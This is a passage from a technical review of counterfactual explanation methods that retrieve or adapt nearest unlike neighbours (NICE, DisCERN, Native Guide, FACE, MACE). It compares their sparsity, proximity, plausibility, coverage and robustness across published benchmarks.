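DisCERN, by Wiratunga and colleagues, also copies values from the NUN until the class changes, but it fixes the order at the start. A separate program, such as LIME or SHAP, estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and DisCERN copies the most important features first. LIME fits a local linear model, much as Nugent and Cunningham did. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Importance can be estimated for either the query's prediction or the neighbour's, and the two may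 give different orders.

Copying in a random order provides a baseline. The table compares it with the best of the four importance-based orders in each dataset:

| Dataset | Features | Average changes, random order | Average changes, best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student activity | 95 | 21.6 | 7.7 |
| Loans | 77 | 21.9 | 5.5 |
| Income | 15 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Credit cards | 15 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Blood alcohol | 5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

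The order in which values are copied matters a lot when there are many features, because copying in a random order includes many values that have little effect on the prediction. It hardly matters with five features. No order was best in every dataset, and even the best one left more than five changes in the two large tables.

Two of the published examples show that a counterfactual can be close to the query and still be poor advice. In the first, a drinker over the limit weighs 80 kg and last ate 90 minutes ago. According to DisCERN, he would be under the limit if he weighed 81 kg and had last eaten 92 minutes ago. The second uses a dataset of how often 74 students opened each item on a course website. For a student with a low predicted grade, the changes that would go with a higher grade include opening one tool 16 more times and opening a solution template less often. Wiratunga and colleagues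 acknowledge that such relationships need not be causal.

Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2022), in *How close is too close?*, replaced LIME and SHAP with integrated gradients. This technique moves in small steps along a straight line from a baseline record to the query and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each feature. It then multiplies each total by the difference between the two records on that feature. The baseline is often a blank input, but here it was the nearest unlike neighbour. The resulting weights therefore describe the change between these two records, which is the change that copying the neighbour's values into the query has to bring about.

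This order needed the fewest changes in their tests, although each change tended to be larger. The total change (the number of changes multiplied by their average size) was lowest with integrated gradients in four of the five datasets. The technique requires a model with gradients, such as a neural network, so it doesn't work with decision trees.

Wijekoon and colleagues also report that NICE found a valid counterfactual for only 82% to 98% of queries, depending on the dataset, which contradicts its guarantee. In their three-class cancer dataset, they counted a result only if it reached one particular class, which could explain some failures. The other four datasets have only two classes, so this can't explain the failures there. Those presumably came from the software or the set-up, because the published algorithm ends with a record that the model has already classified differently.

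### Values between two records

Copying reduces the number of features that differ, but it can't reduce the size of the difference in any one feature. Suppose again that a model approves incomes of £40,000 or more, the applicant earns £38,000, and the nearest approved record is at £42,000. If income is the only feature, NICE can return nothing closer than £42,000. A program that can use values between the two records can return £40,000, the lowest income the model approves.

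In one variant of DisCERN, Wijekoon and colleagues move the neighbour closer to the query. The program places points along the line from the NUN to the query and picks the one closest to the query that the model still puts in the other class. It then copies from a neighbour that combines this point's numerical values with the NUN's categories. Another variant keeps a real record as the neighbour but gives more weight to important features when searching for it. With integrated gradients, both variants changed more features, but each by a smaller amount.

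As published, the first variant checks the class of the point on the line rather than the class of the record that combines that point's numeric values with the NUN's categories. The two classes can differ when the table has categorical features, so this variant may lack the guarantee that plain copying provides.

*Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) extends the idea to many pairs of records. For each pair, the program takes two points with different classes and tests the midpoint between them. The half whose ends still have different classes must cross the boundary, so the program keeps that half and tests its midpoint next. If the points start 1 apart, ten halvings get within 0.001 of the boundary. The program stores the boundary points it finds and retrieves the one closest to the query.

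This is still a nearest-neighbour search, but among points that the program has computed. It gets more candidates from a small dataset, because 1,000 refused and 1,000 approved applicants form a million pairs. But it searches only along lines between two data points, so it can miss a closer part of the boundary that no such line crosses. A boundary point may also specify 2.32 bedrooms or a home halfway between rented and owned, whereas copying a data point preserves real values.

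### Real values in unreal combinations

Methods that only copy values avoid impossible values such as 2.32 bedrooms, but they can still combine values in impossible ways. Suppose a 22-year-old applicant has been in his job for one year, and his NUN is a 45-year-old who has been in hers for 15. If a method copies the 15 years but keeps his age at 22, the counterfactual describes someone who started the job at seven, even though both values come from real people.

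Smyth and Keane did not measure how far their counterfactuals lie outside the data, because they considered such measures irrelevant to a method that takes all its values from real records. This does not follow, since real values guarantee only that each feature is realistic by itself. Brughmans and colleagues' expectation about mixtures and autoencoder error is more convincing. Limiting the changes to two features probably reduces the risk, since most of the query stays intact, but one change was enough in the example of the 22-year-old.

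The pattern of a good pair offers some protection against unrealistic changes. Fay and Hana are real people who differ only in income, which is a reason to think the teacher's income could change without his age or job changing. There is no such evidence when NICE or DisCERN copies one of the neighbour's values without the others.

The model's predicted approval of an impossible applicant is also a weak basis for advice, because its training data contained no similar applicants to support that prediction.

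### Replacing part of a time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the electrical signal of a heartbeat. A limit of two differences makes little sense for a series with hundreds of points. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020) argue in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* that a good counterfactual should instead change a single unbroken segment.

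Their method, Native Guide, retrieves the query's NUN and finds the segment of it that matters most to the classifier. It can do this with a class activation map, which marks the parts of a series that contributed most to a neural network's decision. It then copies the neighbour's values into the same part of the query, starting with a short segment and lengthening it until the class changes. If no shorter segment works, it replaces the whole series and returns the NUN itself. In one example, Native Guide changed part of a normal heartbeat so that the classifier labelled it a heart attack. In another, it changed the part of a coffee sample's light spectrum that carries information about caffeine, which helps distinguish Arabica from Robusta beans.

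Delaney and colleagues found that their counterfactuals were significantly closer to the queries than the NUNs were. They could not have been farther away, because each one equals the query outside the segment and the NUN inside it. The comparison with Wachter and colleagues' optimisation method is more informative. That method also produced counterfactuals closer than the NUN when distance was measured as the sum of the differences, but their largest difference at any single point was greater than the NUN's because the method had inserted erratic spikes.

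The researchers then used four automatic detectors to judge whether each counterfactual lay outside the distribution of the data. The detectors often disagreed, so the table gives the lowest and highest share that any of them flagged:

| Dataset | Training series | Points per series | Native Guide flagged | Optimisation flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF (simulated) | 30 | 128 | 0–50% | 9–69% |
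| Chinatown (traffic) | 20 | 24 | 0–37% | 11–87% |
| Coffee (spectra) | 28 | 286 | 4–37% | 4–43% |
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 100 | 96 | 2–26% | 22–50% |
| GunPoint (motion) | 50 | 150 | 11–30% | 18–57% |

Native Guide did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons, with one tie. But in every dataset, at least one detector flagged a quarter or more of its counterfactuals as unrealistic, so using real segments doesn't guarantee that the whole series is realistic. The published figures don't include the share of untouched real series that the detectors would flag. With only 20 to 100 training series, that share might be large, so mixing segments may not account for all of the flags.

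Adapting a neighbour is difficult partly because the points of a time series depend on one another. In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of such methods, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) note that a change at one moment may require changes at others to keep the pattern realistic. A segment swapped into the query is realistic on its own, but its ends may not join smoothly to the rest of the query, and later parts of the series may no longer follow from it.

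Later methods choose the replacement more finely. *M-CELS* (2024) handles series with several channels, such as simultaneous readings from several sensors. It learns how important each time step is by minimising the sum of three penalties: for a low probability of the target class, for marking many time steps as important, and for abrupt jumps in importance between adjacent steps. Both *M-CELS* and *Info-CELS* (2024) take the neighbour from the class that the model ranks second for the query. With more than two classes, a record from a third class may be closer, so this neighbour isn't always the nearest unlike one.

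*Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* introduces CONFETTI, which starts much as Native Guide does. It copies a segment of the neighbour into the query across all channels and lengthens it until the model's confidence in the new class is high enough. An evolutionary search then tries many ways of restoring the query's own values inside that segment, favouring high confidence, few changes and a small distance from the query. CONFETTI repeats the search with other segment lengths to find the shortest that works. The changes can be scattered, so CONFETTI does not guarantee the unbroken segment that Delaney and colleagues thought important.

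Earlier methods for series with several channels copied larger pieces. CoMTE replaces one whole channel at a time with the neighbour's, while SETS replaces short patterns that are typical of a class. The tscf-eval documentation also lists four ways of blending the query with its NUN for Native Guide, one of which moves every point of the query in a straight line towards the NUN until the prediction changes. This makes the changes smaller but alters the whole series, and the resulting values may not occur in any real series.

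### Retrieval in learned representations

Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two photographs look alike, because moving an object slightly can change thousands of pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* instead looks for neighbours by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from images. The program computes an embedding for every training image and shows the unlike image whose embedding is closest to the query's. The same search works for text.

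The user still sees an unaltered training image, so the counterfactual is native and only the distance function has changed. This can make a distant neighbour close without new data, if the network's embedding is little affected by differences that don't matter, such as an object's position. But a different network may give a different neighbour. The user also can't easily check why the two images are close, since the numbers in an embedding usually have no individual meaning.

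Adapting the neighbour is much harder for images and text than for tabular data. A program can copy or average the numbers in two embeddings and check the predicted class, but the result may not correspond to any possible image or sentence. The program would also need another model to turn the result back into something a person could view or read.

With tabular data, a lender could screen mixtures using the measure that Gemou and colleagues applied to embeddings, the distance to the kth nearest example of the target class. The 22-year-old with 15 years in his job would have no approved applicants very close to him, so the program could discard that mixture and try the next neighbour.

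## Benchmark comparisons with synthetic counterfactuals

To test their NICE algorithm, Brughmans and colleagues compared four versions of it with six other methods on 40 public datasets, each with two classes. On each dataset they trained a neural network and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), and tried to explain each model's predictions for 200 test cases. Across the ten methods, this required 160,000 searches for a counterfactual.

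Two of the ten methods return the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged. One is NICE without its copying step and the other follows the What-If Tool, so they differ only in which labels they check and how they scale numerical features. The remaining versions of NICE change the neighbour to improve sparsity, proximity or plausibility.

The other five methods construct counterfactuals in different ways, and none guarantees a result. One of them, Keane and Smyth's, changes one or two features according to the pattern of a good pair.

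DiCE, introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020), starts from several random points and moves them by gradient descent, taking small steps in the direction that most reduces a total penalty. The penalty grows with distance from the query and with any shortfall in the model's output. It shrinks as the points become more different from one another, so that the user gets several distinct options. The search can end without a valid counterfactual.

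**CFproto** also uses gradient descent, but it adds a penalty for distance from a prototype, a point typical of the other class in the training data. This moves the result closer to real records, and "Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes" reports that it also speeds up the search.

SEDC replaces a query's feature values one at a time with the feature's mean or most common value, always choosing the replacement that moves the model's score furthest towards the other class. If it replaces every value, it arrives at the same average record for every query. The model assigns this record to one of the two classes, so SEDC may fail for queries in that class but always succeeds for queries in the other.

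*GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) uses a genetic algorithm to search for counterfactuals. The first candidates each differ from the query in one feature, or one group of linked features, with new values drawn from the data. The algorithm then repeatedly changes further features, combines pairs of candidates and keeps the hundred best, stopping when the top five are all counterfactuals and no new candidate displaces any of them.

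### Results for the neural network

For each query, the researchers ranked the ten methods from 1 (best) to 10. The table gives the average ranks, with a lower figure being better:

| Method | Validity coverage | Average time | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered NUN (NICE) | 100% | 4 ms | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 |
| Unaltered NUN (What-If Tool) | 100% | 6 ms | 5.33 | 5.34 | 3.11 |
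| NICE for sparsity | 100% | 15 ms | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 |
| NICE for proximity | 100% | 20 ms | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 |
| NICE for plausibility | 100% | 81 ms | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 46 ms | 3.16 | 4.10 | 5.31 |
| CFproto | 76.7% | 19 s | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.86 |
| DiCE | 70.1% | 131 s | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 62.7% | 26 ms | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 |
| GeCo | 49.4% | 1.6 s | 7.43 | 7.95 | 6.09 |

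(The text of the paper gives GeCo a coverage of 32.4%, which conflicts with its table.)

The unaltered neighbour is the fastest and shares first place for plausibility, but it ranks only in the middle for sparsity and proximity. The pattern was the same with the random forest, where the two retrieval methods and NICE's plausibility version tied for first on plausibility. Coverage for the five methods without a guarantee fell to between 39% and 72% with the forest. Every method took longer because a forest's predictions need more computation. Retrieval averaged 62 ms and DiCE about 34 minutes.

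In one example from the Adult census dataset, NICE's adapted versions require fewer changes than the nearest unlike neighbour. The model predicts an income below $50,000 for a 52-year-old woman who works 60 hours a week in sales and has no capital gains. Her nearest unlike neighbour is 54, works 50 hours and has capital gains of $5,178. The sparsity and proximity versions change only her capital gains, while the plausibility version also changes her age.

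A counterfactual that copies only some of a neighbour's feature values can never be less sparse than the neighbour itself. The ranks show that the difference was usually large enough to move NICE from the middle of the ranking to the top. The comparison between versions of NICE is the most dependable in the table, because they all share the same software and never fail to return a counterfactual.

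### What the average ranks conceal

When a search failed, Brughmans and colleagues gave the method the worst rank for that query. This favours methods that always return something. Suppose a method finds the sparsest counterfactual whenever it succeeds but fails on 30% of queries, and no other method fails. With a worst rank of 10, its average rank is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, so a method that came third every time would beat it.

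DiCE's sparsity figures are similar, with failures on 29.9% of queries and an average rank of 3.67. Tied methods share the better rank, so if four of the ten methods fail on the same query, all four rank seventh. Five methods never fail, so a failure ranks sixth at best, and DiCE's failures contributed at least 0.299 × 6 = 1.79 to its average. Its average rank on successful searches was therefore at most (3.67 − 1.79) / 0.701 ≈ 2.7.

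The same calculation gives a range for each of the five methods:

| Method (successful searches only) | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 1.3–2.4 | 2.5–3.6 | 4.0–5.1 |
| CFproto | 3.9–5.2 | 2.3–3.5 | 4.6–5.8 |
| DiCE | 1.0–2.7 | 2.7–4.4 | 5.2–6.9 |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 1.1–3.4 | 2.6–4.9 | 4.7–7.1 |
| GeCo | 4.8–8.9 | 5.9–9.9 | 2.1–6.2 |

Apart from GeCo, these methods look considerably better on sparsity and proximity than the published averages suggest. When they did find a counterfactual, it was probably closer to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour.

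The neighbour's lead on plausibility, however, does not come from the scoring rule. Its average rank of 3.10 includes the queries on which SEDC failed. Even if it ranked first on all of those, it would average 3.7 on the others, which is still better than SEDC's 4.0 or worse. The same holds against CFproto, DiCE and Keane and Smyth's method, and only GeCo might have matched it.

A different objection does apply to the plausibility ranks. The researchers measured plausibility by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and they trained the autoencoder on the same records from which retrieval takes its neighbours. An autoencoder tends to reproduce its training records well, so retrieval has an advantage that constructed counterfactuals cannot have.

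### The same methods in other hands

Brughmans and colleagues designed the winning algorithm, wrote their own versions of two competing methods (the What-If Tool's retrieval and Keane and Smyth's method) and ran DiCE and CFproto without the models' gradients. They withheld the gradients to give every method the same information, and they concede that DiCE and CFproto would be faster with them. Without gradients, a program has to estimate each step from many extra predictions. This is unavoidable for a random forest, which has no gradients, but anyone explaining their own neural network could supply its gradients.

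Results from other teams suggest this mattered a great deal. When Mohammadi and colleagues ran DiCE on small neural networks with gradients, it failed on 2 of 500 queries from Adult and on none from two other datasets. In Schleich and Zhang's comparison, a version of DiCE that uses a pretrained generative network was 15.5 times faster than GeCo, whereas in the table above DiCE is about 80 times slower. The 131 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how long DiCE would take in ordinary use with a neural network. A minority of very long searches probably also inflates that average, because CFproto has a worse average rank for speed than DiCE even though its mean time is seven times shorter.

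GeCo's results conflict even more sharply. Schleich and Zhang tested GeCo on 5,000 cases from Adult and a credit-card dataset, using a decision tree as the model, and it found a counterfactual every time. They also built artificial classifiers that require changes to as many as 12 features, and GeCo succeeded on all 100 queries. These results are hard to reconcile with a coverage of 49%. Last place for sparsity is also hard to explain, because GeCo's search tries single changes first. The set-up seems a likelier cause of the poor scores than the algorithm.

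NICE also did worse when Wijekoon and colleagues ran it; they reported failures despite its guarantee. Methods seem to do worse when a competing team runs them, so the coverage figures for DiCE and GeCo are weak evidence against those methods. The 62.7% coverage for Keane and Smyth's method is more credible because their own later study also suggested coverage well below the 94% in their first.

Schleich and Zhang's benchmark also includes a retrieval baseline, their own version of the What-If Tool's search. On the credit-card data, the neighbours differed from their queries in 3.97 features on average, against 1.27 for GeCo. Retrieval was about as fast as GeCo, which took less than 0.3 seconds per query. Like Brughmans and colleagues, Schleich and Zhang designed the method that won their benchmark, but the two studies agree that an unaltered neighbour is quick to find and differs from the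 query more than necessary.

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods on 18 datasets with shared models and data splits, but it doesn't include plain retrieval. The most similar method it tests is a case-based one that Furman and colleagues call SACE, citing Keane and Smyth. Its counterfactuals were much farther from the queries than the other methods' were. Furman and colleagues conclude that SACE's counterfactuals also fit the data best, though in their detailed results they single out two methods based on generative models for producing counterfactuals in dense regions. DiCE's counterfactuals were the sparsest in this benchmark, which is more consistent with its estimated rank on successful searches than with its published average.

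Two larger surveys add less to this comparison. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, measured properties including minimality, stability, diversity and running time, and found no method that guarantees all of them at once. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* cites his work for treating plain retrieval as a baseline explainer. Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, tested ten approaches on 22 datasets. Martens is also an author of the NICE paper, so this study is not a fully independent check on NICE.

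### Why 100% and 11% are both right

Retrieval has 100% coverage in the NICE benchmark, but Keane and Smyth found that only about 11% of cases had a good native counterfactual. The NICE figure measures validity coverage, while Keane and Smyth's measures explanatory coverage, which only counts counterfactuals that differ from the case in at most two features.

The woman in sales is covered in the first sense, because retrieval finds her a neighbour. But that neighbour differs from her in three features (age, hours and capital gains), so it is not a good counterfactual. Unless another record differs from her in at most two features, she is uncovered in the second sense. If a lender used retrieval to explain 1,000 refusals and its data resembled Keane and Smyth's five datasets, every applicant would receive a record, but only about 110 would have any record within two features. The average of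 3.97 differences in Schleich and Zhang's test, nearly twice that limit, also suggests that a retrieved neighbour is often not a good counterfactual.

The success rate of Keane and Smyth's method in the NICE benchmark is a measure of explanatory coverage, since the method never changes more than two features. It succeeded on 62.7% of queries for the neural network and 48.3% for the random forest, both far above the 11% for unaltered records.

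Validity coverage also falls below 100% when constraints make some records ineligible. Schleich and Zhang required, among other things, that age and education never decrease and that sex, marital status and native country stay the same. Retrieval then found no eligible neighbour for 2.1% of the queries from Adult, a dataset of about 45,000 people. In one example, a 49-year-old had no eligible neighbour, while GeCo found that a capital gain of $4,787 would be enough to change the prediction.

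### How much distance retrieval gives away

An average rank of 5 doesn't show whether the neighbour is slightly too far away or ten times too far. To find out, one needs the true nearest counterfactual, whether or not it is in the data. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, compute it with a program called MACE, to any chosen precision:

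1. Translate the trained model and the distance function into logical formulas. In a decision tree, for example, each path from the root to a leaf becomes a condition such as "if income is below £40,000 and the applicant rents, refuse".
2. Run a solver on these formulas, together with the requirements that the prediction differ and that the distance be at most δ. The solver either finds such a point or proves that none exists.
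3. Start with δ halfway between 0 and the greatest possible distance, which is 1. If a point exists, search the lower half of the interval next, and otherwise the upper half. Repeat until the interval is shorter than the chosen tolerance.

Ten halvings narrow the distance to within 0.001, and 17 to within 0.00001. MACE considers only points with valid categories and numerical values inside the range of the data, so it would not propose a grade average of −1.6.

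Karimi and colleagues compared the results with plain retrieval, which they call Minimum Observable. They took 500 people with unfavourable predictions from each of three datasets: Adult, a credit-card dataset, and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. The table shows how much closer the exact counterfactual was, as an average percentage of the neighbour's distance under the L1 norm:

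| Model | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 81% | 96% | 5% |
| Random forest | 82% | 97% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | 93% | 82% | 6% |
| Neural network | 93% | 96% | 3% |
| *Records* | *45,222* | *29,623* | *5,278* |
| *Features* | *12* | *14* | *5* |

These percentages measure the excess in real data. Nearly all of the distance to the neighbour is excess on Adult and Credit, but hardly any is on COMPAS, even though COMPAS is by far the smallest dataset. COMPAS has only five features, and four of them (race, sex, age group and degree of charge) take only a few values each, so about five thousand people can fill most of the possible combinations. This is good evidence that the number of features matters more than the number of records, as the idealised calculation of the excess predicted.

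The gap is smaller, though still large on Adult and Credit, when measured by the number of features changed rather than the total size of the changes. The exact counterfactuals changed 47% to 62% fewer features than the neighbours on Adult, 67% to 80% fewer on Credit and 1% to 3% fewer on COMPAS.

A large percentage saving can be a small reduction in distance. With the decision tree on Credit, tightening the solver's tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised the average saving from 66% to 96%. The looser setting can overshoot the true minimum distance by at most 0.001, so some of the neighbours must have been within about 0.003 of their queries. For those neighbours, a 96% saving shortens the distance by at most about 0.003.

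The exact counterfactual is also not always the better explanation, because it lies at the decision boundary. Karimi and colleagues warn that a very fine tolerance may lead to advice that a few dollars would have changed the decision, which could undermine a person's trust. They attribute this to the model rather than the search. A neighbour some way beyond the boundary avoids such advice, although the method is not designed to do so.

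Restricting which features may change increases the distance to retrieved neighbours more than the distance to exact counterfactuals. For the random forest on Adult, 92% of the neighbours differed from their queries in age, compared with 20% of the exact counterfactuals. The researchers then repeated the search for the affected queries with age held fixed. The exact counterfactuals became twice as distant on average, while the neighbours became about three and a half times as distant. An exact search can compensate by changing any other feature, but retrieval can only choose among records of people of the same age.

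MACE's precision makes it much slower than retrieval. For the random forest on Adult, retrieval took about 1 second per query and MACE took 85 seconds. For a neural network with only two layers of ten neurons, retrieval took less than 7 seconds and MACE averaged more than 12 hours. Mohammadi and colleagues greatly reduced the search time by expressing the network as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They also calculated in advance which neurons cannot change state near the query, so that the solver has fewer cases to check. On small networks, their method was faster than DiCE and found closer counterfactuals. On larger ones, rounding problems in the solver caused some searches to fail and made some results more distant than the theoretical guarantee allows.

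Brughmans and colleagues left MACE out of their benchmark because its encoding of categories didn't suit their other models, so their results don't show how close NICE's adapted versions come to the true minimum. Schleich and Zhang included MACE and found that GeCo's counterfactuals were closer on average, which is possible because they ran MACE's solver with a tolerance of 0.001. In one example from the Adult dataset, MACE's counterfactual required a capital gain of $4,826 and a capital loss of $20, while GeCo's required only a capital gain of $4,787. A heuristic search can therefore get about as close as an exact solver at a practical tolerance, and GeCo did so about 20 times faster.

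## Plausibility, reachability and robustness to a changed model

The main argument for showing an unaltered neighbour, even though it is farther from the query, is that it is real. Brughmans and colleagues agree with Smyth and Keane that a real record is plausible by definition. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* retrieves training instances because constructed explanations may be unrealistic.

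### Counterfactuals with no data behind them

A classifier assigns a class to every point in feature space, including regions where it had no training data. A random forest may, for example, approve applicants in a small pocket of a region where it otherwise refuses them, although the data contain no approved applicant in that pocket. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) warn in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* that a search for the closest counterfactual can end in such a pocket. The lender would then be advising the applicant to aim for a profile whose approval has no support in the training data.

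They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path links it to a training instance that the model correctly puts in the same class, and the path never crosses the decision boundary. In practice they replace the path with a chain of points that all have the counterfactual's predicted class, each less than a small distance ε from the next. Their test measures the risk around a query in four steps:

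1. Find the query's nearest unlike neighbour among the records that the model classifies correctly, and draw a ball around the query that just reaches it.
2. Sample many random points in the ball and keep those that the model puts in the neighbour's class.
3. Group the points, so that points less than ε apart share a group. The points grouped with the neighbour are justified.
4. Sample the shell between this neighbour and the next nearest one, to see whether the remaining groups connect to a record farther out. Continue outwards until every group has either reached a record or stopped growing.

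Laugel and colleagues ran the test on random forests and one support vector machine, another type of classifier:

| Dataset | Model | Queries with unjustified points nearby | Average share of unjustified points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | Forest | 37% | 7% |
| Iris | Forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Boston housing | Forest | 63% | 16% |
| Boston housing | Support vector machine | 29% | 6% |
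| Recidivism | Forest | 81% | 27% |

(The Iris average is probably a slip for 5%. A second test used Iris flowers with a share above 25%, and even one of those would have raised the average well above 0.05%.)

The second test applied three counterfactual methods only to queries for which more than a quarter of the sampled points were unjustified. Between 63% and 83% of the resulting counterfactuals were justified on the two simple datasets, and between 84% and 100% on the housing and recidivism data. Unjustified pockets are common, but even near the worst of them, searches on real data usually found justified counterfactuals.

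A nearest unlike neighbour that the model classifies correctly always meets the definition, because it is the training instance that the definition requires. A neighbour chosen on its prediction alone can fail if the model has misclassified it and it is the only training instance in an isolated region of its predicted class. In the earlier example of the clerk's errors, the record at £40,000 has the wrong recorded outcome but still meets the definition, because the model approves every income between it and the correctly classified record at £42,000.

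Passing the justification test is a weak guarantee of plausibility. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression cannot produce unjustified counterfactuals, because its boundary is flat and a straight path joins any two points on the same side. Even a counterfactual applicant aged 140 would therefore pass. The measured risk of unjustified counterfactuals also depends on coverage, because the ball searched around an instance must reach its nearest unlike neighbour. Where data are sparse, the ball is larger and includes more regions without training data.

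### Real records that are outliers or out of reach

A real record can still be very unusual. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) scored counterfactuals by the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A score near 1 is ordinary, and higher scores are more unusual. Retrieved neighbours averaged between 1.05 and 1.34 on four datasets. They scored lower than counterfactuals from a gradient search like that of Wachter and colleagues on three of the four, but on the Adult census data the gradient search scored slightly lower, at 1.29 against 1.34. When the researchers accepted only records that would keep their class under fairly large changes to the model, the average on Adult rose to 2.78, although all of these were unaltered training records.

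Errors in the data are another problem. Requiring the model to classify the neighbour correctly removes a mislabelled record only if the model disagrees with the wrong label. If the model has memorised the wrong label, the record will remain. A record with a mistyped income can also pass this check.

Even an accurate and typical record may describe a state that the person can't reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a life insurer that advises an applicant with a severe disability to do more sport. Similarly, an applicant can't erase a past illness from their medical history.

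In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) separate hard constraints, which experts specify, from soft constraints, which their program infers from the data by causal analysis. Hard constraints are easy to add to retrieval because the program only has to discard the records that break them, but the nearest remaining neighbour can then be far away, or there can be none, as the benchmarks on Adult showed. Soft constraints are more difficult to add. For example, a low-skilled mortgage applicant is free to double their salary but, as Poyiadzi and colleagues point out, may have to gain skills first.

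### Following a chain of real records

The FACE algorithm of Poyiadzi and colleagues returns a real record, but chooses it by the route that leads there. It treats the training records as points in a graph and joins two of them if they are closer than a set threshold and the move between them is permitted. (The printed pseudocode garbles this condition, but the text makes the intention clear.) FACEGroup, which compared coverage by gender and race, later used similar chains. The cost of a step between records i and j is

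cost(i, j) = −log(density halfway between them) × d(i, j)

so a step through a sparse region costs more than an equally long one through a dense region. The user can also set a minimum density and a minimum model confidence for the final record, which excludes outliers and borderline cases. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the eligible record with the cheapest route from the query.

An example with six invented applicants shows how the result can differ from the nearest unlike neighbour. The model approves anyone who earns £30,000 or more, and each year of training or £5,000 of income by which two applicants differ adds 1 to the distance between them.

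| Applicant | Training | Income | Decision | Distance from Jo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo (the query) | None | £20,000 | Refused | – |
| Kim | 1 year | £20,000 | Refused | 1 |
| Leo | 1 year | £25,000 | Refused | 2 |
| Mia | 2 years | £25,000 | Refused | 3 |
| Ned | 2 years | £30,000 | Approved | 4 |
| Ola | None | £35,000 | Approved | 3 |

Ola is Jo's nearest unlike neighbour, and matching her record would mean Jo earning £15,000 more without any training. With a distance threshold of 1.5, FACE links Jo to Kim, Kim to Leo, Leo to Mia and Mia to Ned. Ola is at least 3 from everybody and has no links, so FACE returns Ned. Jo learns that two years of training and earning £10,000 more would be enough, and that other people occupy each position along the way.

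A threshold of 3 would also allow the direct step from Jo to Ola. If the density is 0.5 halfway along each short step and 0.1 halfway along any step to Ola, the route to Ned has a total weight of at most 4 × 0.69, about 2.8. The lowest-weight route to Ola has a total weight of 3 × 2.30, about 6.9, so FACE still returns Ned.

If Leo's record were missing, the chain would have a gap of 2 between Kim and Mia. With the threshold at 1.5, FACE would then return nothing, although two approved applicants are in the data. Retrieval would still return Ola, because Leo was refused, like Jo, and his record does not affect retrieval. FACE therefore depends on coverage in a way that plain retrieval does not, since it needs Leo's record to connect Kim to Mia. A threshold of 2 would close this gap. In their demonstration on artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues likewise start with strict settings that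 give no counterfactual and relax them until one appears. Settings that were relaxed too far gave poor counterfactuals.

Their only other experiment turned two handwritten zeros into eights through a series of real images, so there is little evidence that FACE gives people better advice. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) rightly treats the idea that such a path corresponds to an achievable change as a hypothesis. Kim, Leo and Mia are different people recorded at the same time, and perhaps none of them ever moved from one position to the next.

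According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), one implementation of FACE needs memory proportional to the square of the number of records, so the researchers ran it on only a sample of their data. For the 45,222 records of Adult, the full pairwise table would have about two billion entries, or 16 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Sampling reduces the memory needed but leaves more gaps in the chains.

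### Whether the answer survives another model

A lender may replace its model while an applicant is still acting on the explanation. A counterfactual is robust to this change if the new model also puts it in the desired class. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) defines robustness as keeping that class with at least a chosen probability for a new model drawn at random from those that retraining could produce.

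Brughmans and colleagues had trained both a neural network and a random forest on each of their 40 datasets, so they could check whether a counterfactual for one model also worked for the other:

| Method | Found for the network, valid for the forest | Found for the forest, valid for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered NUN (NICE) | 94.3% | 80.9% |
| Unaltered NUN (What-If Tool) | 85.6% | 78.7% |
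| NICE for plausibility | 81.3% | 69.6% |
| NICE for proximity | 68.7% | 62.8% |
| NICE for sparsity | 68.3% | 64.4% |
| DiCE | 54.9% | 76.0% |
| GeCo | 47.6% | 42.2% |
| SEDC | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| CFproto | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 43.4% | 40.4% |

The percentages seem to cover only successful searches, since DiCE found a counterfactual for just 63.3% of the forest's queries but scored 76.0%. Real neighbours did best in both columns. NICE, which copies only some of a neighbour's values, lost much of that advantage, presumably because it stops copying as soon as the class changes and so tends to end just past the decision boundary.

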